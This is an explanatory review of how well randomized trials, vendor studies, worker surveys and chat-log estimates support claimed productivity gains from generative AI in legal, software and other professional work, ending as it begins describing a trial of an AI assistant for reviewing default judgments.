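# How well experiments support the claimed productivity gains from AI in professional work

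## What counts as a productivity gain and how it is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, program code or other material on request. Lawyers, consultants, programmers and office workers use it to draft, summarize and search, and many believe it has made them much faster. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Yet one careful trial found that experienced software developers took longer with AI than without it, and company accounts often show little gain. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things.

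### Time saved and output per hour

A time saving is the percentage by which AI shortens a task. A productivity gain is a rise in the output, of a given quality, that a worker produces per hour. The two numbers differ even when they describe the same event. Suppose that a task takes T hours without AI, and that AI removes a share s of that time. The worker now needs (1 − s)T hours, and so finishes 1/((1 − s)T) tasks an hour instead of 1/T. Output per hour has risen by

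1/(1 − s) − 1

If AI saves a quarter of the time (s = 0.25), output per hour rises by 33%. If it saves half (s = 0.5), output per hour rises by 100%. A saving of 75% raises it by 300%, and a saving of 80% raises it by 400%. When AI has made a task very short, a small error in timing the task therefore causes a large error in the claimed gain.

"50% faster" may mean half the time, which doubles output per hour, or 50% more output per hour, which saves only 33% of the time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the trial that found the slowdown, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) divided the average time with AI by the average time without it and subtracted one, so −50% means half the time. They called negative values a speedup, but acknowledged that this was loose usage, since a speedup is properly a change in a rate.

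The conversion is valid only if the work is as good as before and the measured time covers the whole job. Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to write a research memo. With a draft from a chatbot, the writing takes two hours, so someone who timed only the writing would report a 100% gain in output per hour. But the draft cites cases, and the lawyer spends another hour and a half checking that each one exists and supports the point. The memo has now taken three and a half hours, a time saving of 12.5% and a productivity gain of 14%. If a supervising partner then finds a misread statute and fixing it takes half an hour, the gain is zero.

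Quality can also fall without anyone spending time to repair it, and some researchers include it in the measure. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), the registry entry for a trial with law students, defines productivity as a quality score divided by minutes. The score is the average of five marks, for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, each on a scale from 1 to 7. If the lawyer's memo earns a 6 after 240 minutes without AI and a 5.25 after 210 minutes with it, productivity is 0.025 points a minute in both cases, because the drop in quality cancels the time saved.

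However, the ratio can rank useless work above careful work. A useless memo that earned the minimum mark of 1 after ten minutes would score 0.1, four times as much as the careful one. Reporting time and quality separately is more informative than reporting only their ratio.

### Speed and value

Output per hour still counts all finished tasks equally, and AI changes which tasks people take on. A METR note on definitions (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The original work now takes six hours instead of eight, a 33% gain in output per hour. But the engineer still works eight hours, and now writes four documents and eight pull requests. That work would have taken twelve hours without AI,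 so the gain measured on the new mix of tasks is 50%.

The gain in value, meaning how much more the day's work is worth, lies between those two figures if the engineer divides the day sensibly and judges correctly where AI helps. In METR's illustration, a day's value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. With AI, that value rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

The range widens as AI gets better at part of the job. If a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour now, the same calculation gives 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. An engineer in that position could truthfully say "this would have taken me three times as long", but that would overstate the gain in value. Answers to METR's survey showed a similar gap, with a median speed gain of threefold and a median value gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on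 how the question was worded. One reason may be what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but matters little to the project.

Estimates based on tasks from records of AI use have the same problem. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own staff working with a coding tool. It had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed unaided, and compared that with the time the staff had spent. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, and METR treated these factors as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

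The volume of output also does not establish the size of a productivity gain. METR (2026) considered researchers at the AI company Anthropic whose code output had grown eightfold. That increase is equally consistent with coding being at least 23 times as fast and the extra code being worth little, and with coding having sped up far less and the extra code being worth a great deal.

### How a trial isolates the effect of AI

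Every one of these gains is a comparison with work done without AI. In a survey, workers imagine how they would have done without it. Other studies compare people who use AI with people who do not, but the second group may be slower workers to begin with or may have harder work, a distortion called a selection effect. A randomized trial removes this effect by letting chance decide which people or tasks get AI. The people or tasks without AI form the control group, and their results are used to estimate what would have happened without it. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, regard removing selection effects as usually the most important advantage of randomization, because chance balances the groups even on characteristics that nobody knew to matter.

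In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) randomly split sixty law students into two groups and had everyone write a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. One group used GPT-4, then the most advanced general-purpose AI model, for the complaint and the contract. The other used it for the handbook and the memo. Each assignment therefore produced about thirty papers with AI and thirty without, and every student worked both with and without AI.

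The students timed themselves. They received a flat fee, because hourly pay would have rewarded slowness, and were told to work as if for a cost-conscious client. Twenty-two dropped out, and students from a waiting list replaced them. Dropouts can upset the balance created by random assignment, but both groups had two assignments to do without AI, so a dislike of working without it would have caused dropouts in both.

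Choi and his co-authors graded the papers blind, without knowing who had written each one, how long it had taken or whether the writer had used GPT-4. Graders who expect AI-assisted work to be polished or careless tend to see it that way. Hopewell and colleagues report that trials have usually exaggerated their effects when they could have used blinding but did not. The students, however, knew whether they were using GPT-4, so their expectations could still have influenced how hard they worked and how they recorded their time.

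Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to report only the results that favor the tool. When they can choose among time taken, five quality scores and several subgroups, they can often find some comparison that does. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (2020) recommends fixing the design and analysis in advance, posting the plan publicly before seeing any outcomes, and reporting every analysis in it. The registration date is therefore the first thing to check. The students in the trial that Barry and colleagues registered worked between October 1 and November 4, 2024, and the registration is dated December 20. It documents what the researchers measured, but it cannot show that they chose those measures before seeing the results. A plan can help even when the data already exist, according to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025), but a late one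 gives weaker protection.

A trial yields one estimate, and a different random assignment would have yielded another. A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. The method for calculating a 95% interval captures the true effect in 95 of every 100 trials, over many repetitions. METR (2026) ran a second trial with some of the software developers from the first, and estimated that AI now shortened their tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. In output per hour, that interval runs from a 61% gain to an 8% loss, so the result is compatible with a large benefit and with none.

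The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for differences between the developers who enrolled and those who did not. METR considered the second trial an unreliable guide mainly because many developers who did not want to work without AI had declined to take part.

### Randomizing people or tasks, in exercises or real work

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 Google software engineers to do the same programming task with or without three AI features. Because engineers differ a good deal in speed, a trial of this kind needs many of them to separate the tool's effect from differences between people. Becker and colleagues randomized tasks instead of people. Their 16 developers listed 246 jobs that needed doing in their own projects, and for nearly every job a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use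 AI. An estimate was possible with so few people because each developer's unaided tasks served as the control for that developer's aided ones.

A drawback of randomizing tasks is that participants know a task may be assigned to be done without AI, and they can act on that knowledge. In METR's second trial, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR could instead assign each developer to use AI, or not to use it, for every task. It expects that this would reduce these problems, but would also drive away more of the developers who dislike working without AI and make small effects harder to detect.

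In an experiment on legal work, Barry and colleagues split 153 students into three groups and rotated each group through no AI and two AI tools over six assignments. Each student did two assignments under each condition and could not choose which ones to do with AI.

Most of these assignments were set exercises, in which everyone does the same task so that a grader can compare the results directly. But such exercises are short and self-contained, and they require little of the background knowledge that real work depends on. Becker and colleagues point to an early trial that asked programmers to build a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of the text the models were trained on. AI may look better on it than on ordinary programming.

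A field experiment, a randomized trial on people's real work, is more realistic than a lab experiment but tends to lack a common measure of output. The Decoder, a technology news site, described one with 7,137 knowledge workers in 66 companies, in which active users of an AI tool spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers found no clear sign of how workers used those two hours, so the experiment showed a time saving but did not clearly show a productivity gain. Field experiments with programmers have counted lines of code or pull requests, but these counts can rise simply because AI writes wordier code or people split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned.

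### The tools under test

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, answers typed requests in conversation, and the user checks and applies the answers. A retrieval-augmented tool looks up documents, such as court decisions, before it writes, which should reduce hallucinations (false statements or invented sources presented as fact). A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. An agent carries out a series of actions, such as searching files, editing them and running commands, without constant input from the user.

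Commercial products mix these types, and a trial result applies to the product and version tested. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), which reports the trial that Barry and colleagues registered, compared working without AI to using Vincent AI, a retrieval-augmented legal tool, or o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. The developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues mostly used Cursor, a code editor with both a chat window and an agent.

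Agents also make time savings harder to measure. Some developers told METR that they worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the task had taken them. When one person has several agents at work, they can't simply record the hours spent on each task, so there is no reliable figure for time saved to convert into output per hour.

### Task, worker, firm and economy

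Researchers claim gains at four levels, and a sound figure for one level does not carry over to the next. Most trials measure single tasks, such as how long a memo took and what mark it earned. A worker's productivity depends on everything they get done in a week, and AI may not affect most of that work. If memos fill a tenth of the hypothetical lawyer's week and AI halves the time they take, output per hour rises by 100% on memos but by only about 5% over the whole week, because the same week's work takes 95% as long. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, the economist Imas makes the same point about programmers, who may write code twice as fast but still have to wait for reviews and attend meetings.

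For a firm, the usual measure is revenue per employee, which depends on prices and demand as well as effort. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives and estimated that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025, less than the improvement the executives perceived. For a whole economy, statisticians divide output by hours worked across all businesses. The result depends on how many firms have adopted AI and for how much of their work, but also on everything else that affected output or hours that year. Imas wrote in March 2026 that the latest American figures, after a large upward revision, were beginning to show signs of a gain from AI.

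## Where vendors' and surveys' figures come from

Most time savings that companies and newspapers quote come from vendors' studies of their own customers, employers' pilots, surveys of workers, and estimates that a language model makes by reading chat records, rather than from randomized trials. None of the examples below has a control group, so someone has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and any error in that guess makes the reported saving wrong too.

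Few employers keep records that could correct such guesses. In the *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* from Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, only 18% of the professionals surveyed said that their organizations collect figures on the return from AI. Another 40% did not know whether theirs did.

### Vendors' studies of their customers

The best-known claim about Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, is that "power users" save nearly 37 hours a month. It comes from a study that Harvey commissioned and the research firm RSGI conducted independently and published in November 2025. SenGupta (2026), who runs RSGI, repeated the claim that January in *Power Users*, a post on Harvey's website. According to Legal IT Insider's *RSGI releases first-of-its-kind study into the value and adoption* (2025), RSGI held hour-long interviews in October 2025 with 40 paying customers,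 29 law firms and 11 in-house legal teams.

These customers estimated how much time their lawyers saved. Legal IT Insider's *The Impact of Legal AI* reports that 72% of the law firms and 90% of the in-house teams gave an estimate. On average, law firms put the saving at 36.9 hours a month for power users and 15.7 hours for standard users, and in-house teams put it at 28.3 and 11.8. Each firm decided which of its users counted as power users, typically 20% to 30% of them. These estimates imply that the average Harvey user at a law firm saved 20 to 22 hours a month. RSGI also gave a combined average of 34.1 hours for power users, which is what one gets by counting each organization once, so a team of 30 counts as much as a firm of 5,000.

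The choice of customers pushes the figures up. Harvey had about 700 clients, and its head of customer engagement told Legal IT Insider that it would have made no sense to select ones that had only just bought the product. Most of the 40 selected customers had used it for at least a year, so a firm that tried Harvey and gave up had little chance of being interviewed. *Legal AI is embedding fast*, an article on the legal services site Legal.io, adds that only six law firms and two in-house teams had a structured way of calculating their return. Lawyers were spending the time they saved on other work rather than working fewer hours. The estimates may or may not subtract the time lawyers spent checking Harvey's output, depending on how each customer calculated them. RSGI had only opinions on quality, with 55% of participants saying that lawyers who used Harvey performed better than those who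 did not, and many of the rest saying it was too early to tell.

RSGI repeated the exercise between April and June 2026 with a survey of 57 law firms and 25 in-house teams, plus 54 interviews. Legal IT Insider's *RSGI's second Harvey report shows jump in adoption* (2026) reports that power users at law firms save 11 hours a week, up from 8.5. The software had improved and lawyers had had more practice, but RSGI had also surveyed a larger group of firms, so the rise does not measure progress among the same people. While 61% of the law firms said they had proactively discussed Harvey's efficiencies with clients, only 4% of in-house teams said their law firms had raised the subject. The in-house teams may not be clients of these firms, but the gap is wide enough to make the firms' answers hard to take at face value.

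OpenAI's figures rest on a much larger sample of individual workers. *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises. Users of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large companies, said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes per active day, meaning a day on which they used the product. By this measure, someone who uses it five days a week would save between 3.3 and 5 hours a week, but someone who uses it on two days would save between 80 minutes and two hours. The average excludes people who never use it.

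Three-quarters of the workers also said they could now complete tasks they previously could not. A worker who counts the hours such a task would have taken without AI reports a large saving, even though the working day is no shorter.

OpenAI also matched the answers to usage records. Workers who reported saving more than ten hours a week had used eight times as many credits, which measure computing use, as workers who reported saving nothing. OpenAI presents this as evidence that gains increase with use. It could equally mean that people whose work suits AI both use it more and save more. In that case, pushing everyone else to use it heavily would achieve much less.

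A newer OpenAI study measures only use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to the company's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April 20 and November 22, 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. This growth suggests that workers find the models useful, but it doesn't show how much time each request saved.

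Some widely repeated figures from Thomson Reuters' annual "Future of Professionals" survey are predictions. In 2024, more than 2,200 professionals in law, tax and compliance expected AI to free up four hours a week within a year and twelve within five years (Carrier Management, 2024). In the 2025 edition, respondents predicted five hours a week, or about 240 hours over the next year, worth $19,000 per professional (Legal Support Network, *The Future of Professionals in 2025 by Thomson Reuters*, 2025). That values each hour at about $79, which assumes that people fill the freed time with work worth as much as the work AI took over.

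For the latest edition, *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April 2026. The report's main comparison is now between workplaces. Where the firm or department had a named AI strategy, 66% of professionals said that AI was meeting or exceeding expectations for creating value, against 22% where there was no active strategy. This does not show that strategies work, since firms that are already doing well with AI have more reason to write one. In the foreword, the chief executive, Steve Hasker, writes that in many organizations the expected improvements in quality, speed and efficiency "have not yet materialized", and blames the organizations rather than the tools. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools, so it has an interest in blaming the organizations, but admitting the shortfall goes against its interest and is more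 informative than the survey comparison.

Some figures for the return on AI are estimates for a hypothetical customer. For its *Total Economic Impact* study of Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, Forrester interviewed four decision-makers and combined their experiences into an imaginary company with $10 billion in revenue, 70 attorneys and 10 paralegals. It estimated a 284% return on investment for this company. In a companion study, Forrester estimated that senior associates and partners at a composite law firm saved up to 2.5 hours a week. Because the 284% figure is based on four interviews, one enthusiastic customer could change it considerably.

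### Employers' own pilots

An employer deciding whether to buy a tool has more reason than the vendor to want an accurate figure. Ashurst, a law firm based in London, ran one of the more careful pilots between November 2023 and March 2024. More than 400 staff tested three AI tools, but not on client work. Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers' Drafting Time in Half, UK's Ashurst Says* (2024) reports that lawyers saved 45% of the time on the first draft of a legal brief, 59% on industry and sector reports, and 80% on corporate filings that required extracting information from a company's articles of association.

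Each percentage is a share of the time the lawyers estimated the work would have taken without AI. The saving on a brief was about 2.5 hours, which implies that they expected it to take about 5.5 hours without AI and spent about 3 hours with it. If they overestimated by one hour and the true unaided time was 4.5 hours, the saving falls from 45% to 33%, and the gain in output per hour falls from 83% to 50%. Detecting such an error would require a control group.

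Ashurst checked quality, which few vendors' studies do. A panel of four lawyers judged summaries of UK cases without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI output was at least as accurate as a human lawyer's first draft in 67% of cases, but the human work scored higher for accuracy on average. The AI's accuracy also varied more, so a lawyer can't safely skip checking it. The time savings, however, were for briefs, filings and reports, and they don't account for any time partners spent correcting the drafts.

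### Surveys of workers

A survey of the general population avoids vendors' selection of satisfied customers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a survey of American workers in March 2026. About 55% had used AI for at least one of eleven tasks, such as searching for information or writing, and 70% of those had done so in the last week. The Bureau asked these recent users how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without AI. Ten percent said none, 25% said less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 15% said three to four, and 15% said more than four. Another 3% said they had lost time by using AI.

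The question is better than most because it covers all of a person's work and lets respondents report a loss. A careful respondent will subtract the time spent writing prompts and checking results. But respondents still have to imagine how the week would have gone without AI, and the question doesn't cover whether the work was as good.

Economists have asked American workers a very similar question every quarter. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that time savings equaled 2.16% of the hours worked by all employed adults aged 18 to 64 in the first quarter of 2026, counting people who do not use AI as saving nothing.

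The Census answers give nearly the same result. If we count each band at its midpoint, and "more than four hours" as six, the average person who used AI in the last week saved about two hours. Averaged over all workers, that is about 0.8 hours each, or 2% of a 40-hour week. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend much on who runs the survey. It doesn't show that workers' answers are accurate, since any tendency to overestimate would affect both surveys.

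The table below converts the figures to hours per person per week, assuming a 40-hour week where the source gives a percentage. Much of the difference between large and small figures comes from whom the average includes.

| Whom the average covers | Hours saved per week | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power users of Harvey at law firms, spring 2026 | 11 | Legal IT Insider |
| Standard users of Harvey at law firms, October 2025 | about 3.6 | Legal IT Insider |
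| ChatGPT Enterprise users active five days a week, 2025 | 3.3 to 5 | OpenAI |
| US workers who used AI in the last week, March 2026 | about 2 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| All employed US adults aged 18 to 64, early 2026 | about 0.9 | Bick and colleagues |

Opinion polls usually ask whether AI has helped or hurt productivity, not by how much. Gallup questioned 23,717 US employees in February 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports that 65% felt positive about AI's effect on productivity. Someone who saves five minutes a day could truthfully give that answer. *Study* (Cawley, 2026), a news article on Gallup's findings, reports that 7% saw a negative effect and only 12% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how their organization works. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) covers a later Gallup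 survey, in which frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

People also tend to overstate survey findings when they repeat them. The Census Bureau's own headline describes workers as completing "tasks" one to two hours faster, although the question was about their work as a whole. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) then applied the one-third who gave that answer to everyone who uses AI on the job, but the Bureau had asked only those who had used it in the last week. The group is about 12% of all workers. Similarly, *AI to free up 240 hours per year for lawyers, report says* (Croft, 2025) turned the prediction by Thomson Reuters' respondents into a statement that professionals using AI will save that much time.

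### How an average obscures a few heavy users

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent American surveys of time saved. Researchers at Northeastern University surveyed 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026. They found that 33% of workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. The 9% who say it saves them eight hours or more account for more than half of all the hours saved.

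In an invented example that fits these proportions, 9 of 100 workers save ten hours a week each, 24 save three hours each, and 67 save nothing. The nine heavy users account for 90 of the 162 hours saved, or 56%. The average saving is 1.6 hours across all workers, 4.9 hours among the 33 who save time, and ten hours among the heavy users, while the median worker saves nothing. A vendor could correctly quote ten hours and a national statistician 1.6 for the same workplace.

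The total also depends heavily on whether those few people judged their own savings correctly. If three of the nine exaggerated and really saved two hours each, the total for all 100 workers would fall by 15%. This matters for the Northeastern survey because its respondents come from an online panel that people choose to join, not from a random sample. The researchers set quotas and weighted the answers to match the population on age, gender, education and similar traits, but these adjustments don't correct careless answers.

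The savings are also concentrated in certain fields. Three in four workers in information and technology say AI saves them at least an hour a week, as do half of those in professional services, but only 26% in health care and social assistance and 20% in hospitality. Among AI users, 83% of those formally trained by their employer report a saving, compared with 67% of the rest. Employers may well train the people whose jobs suit AI best, so the difference probably overstates what training would do for everyone else.

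### Estimates that a model makes from chat logs

Some AI companies have used records of users' conversations, rather than surveys, to estimate time saved. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) of Anthropic sampled 100,000 real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. They had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI and how long it took with AI. Anthropic reported that, by these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude made tasks about 80% faster. If that means 80% less time, a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes and output per hour rises by 400%.

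The method covers a very wide range of real work at little cost and doesn't rely on anyone's memory. TIME nevertheless called it unorthodox and advised readers to take the numbers with a large pinch of salt. Nobody observed either of the two times. A transcript ends when the user closes the chat, so it doesn't include the half hour the user might then spend checking a calculation or rewriting a paragraph, or show whether the user went on to use the result at all. The sample also contains only tasks that people thought worth giving to Claude. All of this makes the saving look larger than it is for typical work.

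In logs from coding agents, messages written by the model can also look just like messages typed by a person. METR, which applied the same ratio of estimated times to its own staff, noted that this can happen when one agent session starts another. It found no obvious errors in a spot check of 100 messages from its most advanced user, so the effect there was probably small.

Failed tasks are a larger problem. Suppose Claude's answer to the 90-minute task is unusable 30% of the time, and the worker then does the whole job by hand. The expected time is 18 minutes plus 30% of 90 minutes, or 45 minutes. The saving drops from 80% to 50%, and the gain in output per hour from 400% to 100%. Anthropic addressed this problem in a later analysis of two million conversations. *Anthropic Economic Index*, a set of notes on that analysis, reports that complex tasks had greater speedups but lower success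 rates, so the raw figures overstate the gain most for the tasks with the largest speedups. gend.co's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a commercial guide to the research, treats the 80% as an upper bound and notes that allowing for failures cut Anthropic's projection for the whole economy by almost half.

Surveyed workers report much smaller time savings from generative AI than Claude estimates. The FRED Blog, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that Americans use generative AI in 6.3% of their work hours and save 2.2% of their work hours by using it. If workers count hours in the same way for both figures, work that now takes 6.3 hours would have taken 8.5 without AI, a time saving of 26%. That is a 35% gain in output per hour, compared with the 400% implied by Claude's estimates. The two sources cover different people and tasks, but workers presumably also count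 some of the prompting, waiting and correcting that a transcript leaves out.

It is also hard to tell from chat logs who is doing the work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared measures from logs with a nationally representative survey and found that the log measures tend to assign too many chats to generic activities common to many occupations. In the survey, generative AI had spread to many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers used it.

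### What surveys can do that trials cannot

Surveys cost less than trials and can reach more people. Northeastern's researchers surveyed more than 20,000 workers in about seven weeks, while Choi and his co-authors tested sixty law students on four assignments. The Northeastern survey includes hotel staff, nurses and bank employees, and nobody has run a trial for many of their tasks. Surveys are also more current than trials. The Census Bureau asked about tools that people were using in March 2026 and published the answers in August. Surveys count people who do not use AI. Trials of a particular tool usually leave these people out, but any estimate for a whole workforce has to include them.

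Other errors can understate the gains. A count of hours misses some of them, such as a better memo written in the same time. Employers estimating for their staff can miss AI use they don't know about. In Thomson Reuters' 2026 survey, 34% of professionals admitted to using tools that their organization had not approved. Workers may also have a reason to keep quiet. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers told the Northeastern researchers that their employer now expects more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

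Surveys are most useful for following change over time. If workers overestimate their savings by about the same proportion every quarter, a survey overstates the level of savings but still gives the right growth rate. In the series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of hours saved rose by a third, from 1.62% in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.16% a year later. Over roughly the same period, the share of hours worked with AI rose by about half, from 4.1% to 6.3%. The growth in reported savings therefore seems to come mostly from people using AI for more of their work, with little or none from larger savings per hour of use.

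## Speed and quality in trials of legal work

Researchers have run several randomized trials of AI in legal work since 2023, mostly with law students. AI usually cut the time spent on tasks by 12% to 37%, well below the 45% to 80% that Ashurst's lawyers estimated in their firm's pilot. Its effect on quality varied more, from almost nothing with GPT-4 to clear improvements with some newer models.

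### Drafting with GPT-4

In the trial that Choi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2023, the students had several hours of training before they started. GPT-4 then reduced the time they spent on all four assignments, by 32.1% for the contract, 24.1% for the complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), 21.1% for the section of an employee handbook and 11.8% for the client memo. At equal quality, those savings are gains in output per hour of 47%, 32%, 27% and 13%.

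Quality changed little. On the 4-point US grading scale, the average grade rose by 0.24 for the contract, 0.17 for the complaint and 0.07 for the handbook, and fell by 0.07 for the memo. The largest change was smaller than the step from a B to a B+. The memo had the smallest gain in speed and the only drop in quality, perhaps because it depends more on legal analysis than on standard wording.

Where GPT-4 raised grades, it raised them most for the students who had done worst on their unaided assignments. Fast and slow students saved about the same share of their time. An earlier experiment with law school exams also found that GPT-4 helped weaker students, while the best students gained nothing or did slightly worse. Choi and Schwarcz, who ran that experiment, acknowledged several flaws in its design.

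The students also answered a survey before they knew their grades. They expected GPT-4 to improve their speed more than their quality, and they correctly identified the assignments where it improved quality most. This is some evidence that workers can rank tasks by how much AI helps, which is easier than estimating the size of the benefit.

Choi and his co-authors regard their results as almost certainly a lower bound on what AI can do for lawyers, because lawyers will have specialized legal tools, better models than GPT-4, and months instead of hours to practice using AI. This is reasonable as a claim about the tools, but the students in the experiment were writing complaints and contracts that nobody was going to file or sign. The State Bar of California's 2023 guidance tells lawyers to review, validate and correct what an AI produces, and a lawyer who takes that duty seriously may spend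 more time checking than a student does. A better model could therefore save less time in practice than GPT-4 did in the experiment.

### A reasoning model and a legal research tool

Schwarcz and colleagues tested two kinds of AI that lawyers could use by late 2024, a retrieval tool that looked up legal sources and a reasoning model that worked in steps. The retrieval tool, Vincent AI from the legal publisher vLex, wrote its answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reasoning model, o1-preview, had no legal database attached. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), 127 students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan took part. Their six assignments included writing a client email, a legal memo and a persuasive letter, and analyzing a complaint.

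*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the tools cut the time spent on the assignments by 12% to 37%, depending on the task and the tool. GPT-4 saved about the same range of time. But students also produced better work with AI on four of the six assignments, which the researchers described as a marked departure from earlier studies. Schwarcz later said that these tools helped strong students as well as weak ones.

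The improvement varied across the five qualities that the law professors graded. AI raised the marks for clarity, organization and professionalism, and o1-preview also raised the marks for analysis. Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* reports mixed results on accuracy. The average of the five marks gives accuracy and professionalism equal weight, although errors matter more to a client than clumsy writing. The preprint by Schwarcz and colleagues reports that o1-preview introduced some hallucinations into the students' work, while students using Vincent AI had about as many as students using no AI.

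The researchers' main figure is a productivity gain of 50% to 130%. They measure productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes spent, so better work also counts as higher productivity. A 37% time saving at equal quality raises this measure by only 59%. To reach 130%, the average score would also have to rise by about 45%, for example from 4 to 5.8 on the seven-point scale. That would be a very large improvement for an average over dozens of students.

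The way the researchers average may account for part of the difference. The registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, defines the ratio for each completed task, and an average of such ratios gives great weight to people who finish quickly. Suppose two students each need 200 minutes without AI and earn a 5, which is 0.025 points a minute. With AI, one finishes in 60 minutes and the other in 260, and both still earn a 5. Their average time has fallen by 20% with no change in quality, which would normally count as a 25% gain in output per hour. But their ratios are now 0.083 and 0.019, which average 0.051, so productivity on this measure has doubled. If Schwarcz and his co-authors averaged in this way, a few very fast students could have produced much of the gain.

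The reported range of productivity gains has also changed. The 2025 preprint gave 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. The 2026 article in the *Journal of Law and Empirical Analysis* gives 50% to 130% without separating the tools, and the 2025 working-paper record for Schwarcz and colleagues already has the new range. Neither abstract gives a reason. Both ranges include only statistically significant gains, meaning gains that chance alone would rarely produce, so the bottom would rise if the smallest gain were no longer significant. But the top also fell, so the researchers probably recalculated at least some estimates.

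The later range is the better one to quote from the trial, with the caveat that productivity did not rise significantly on the sixth assignment. Leaving out insignificant results makes the gains look larger than the average across all the assignments.

The registered plan was for 153 students, but the results cover 127. As in the GPT-4 trial, each student worked both with and without AI, which limits how much losing students could affect the results. The two law schools and two law firms, Fredrikson & Byron and Robins Kaplan, funded the research. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their tools but did not provide funding. Schwarcz holds a chair named after Fredrikson & Byron, but the firm has no obvious interest in making either tool look good.

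### Reading and checking documents

Junior lawyers also spend a good deal of time reading other people's writing. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to read three complaints and answer questions about each. Some questions had a definite answer in the text, such as the state in a company's address, while others asked for a judgment, such as whether the plaintiff deserved to win. Students were randomly assigned to see the text alone or with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, or both. The web page recorded how long they took, so the trial did not rely on students to time themselves.

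The highlighting shaded each word according to how much weight the model had given it when writing the summary. It cut the time by 30%, a 43% gain in output per hour, and did not lower any of the quality measures. Summaries alone changed neither speed nor quality, and students who had both were faster than students with no AI but slower than those with highlighting alone. This makes sense because students had to find details such as a company's address, which a sentence saying that the defendant wrongfully tried to collect a debt does not contain. Students with a summary therefore had to read both it and the complaint.

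It is less clear why highlighting worked. In a parallel study, highlighting did not change how students divided their time among the sections of a complaint, which suggests that they were not simply skipping the unshaded text.

Two of the four authors, Skylaki and Norkute, work for Thomson Reuters, whose legal editors use the model. The company supplied the tool, and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, paid for the interface and the participants under a contract that guaranteed academic freedom. The researchers also preregistered the study. The choice of documents is a bigger reason for caution than the ties to Thomson Reuters. Two attorneys had rated the model's summaries of 100 complaints, and the experiment drew only on the 58 whose summaries both considered fit to publish. The trial therefore measured the effect of good AI output and did not test how students cope with bad output, which would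 be fairly common in daily use.

A more recent trial did include the AI's mistakes. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default after checking that the papers are in order. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County do this check for as many as 30,000 debt collection cases a year, with about four minutes for each. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant with GPT-4.1 that reads the filings, recommends whether to find each legal requirement met, and quotes the passage it relies on.

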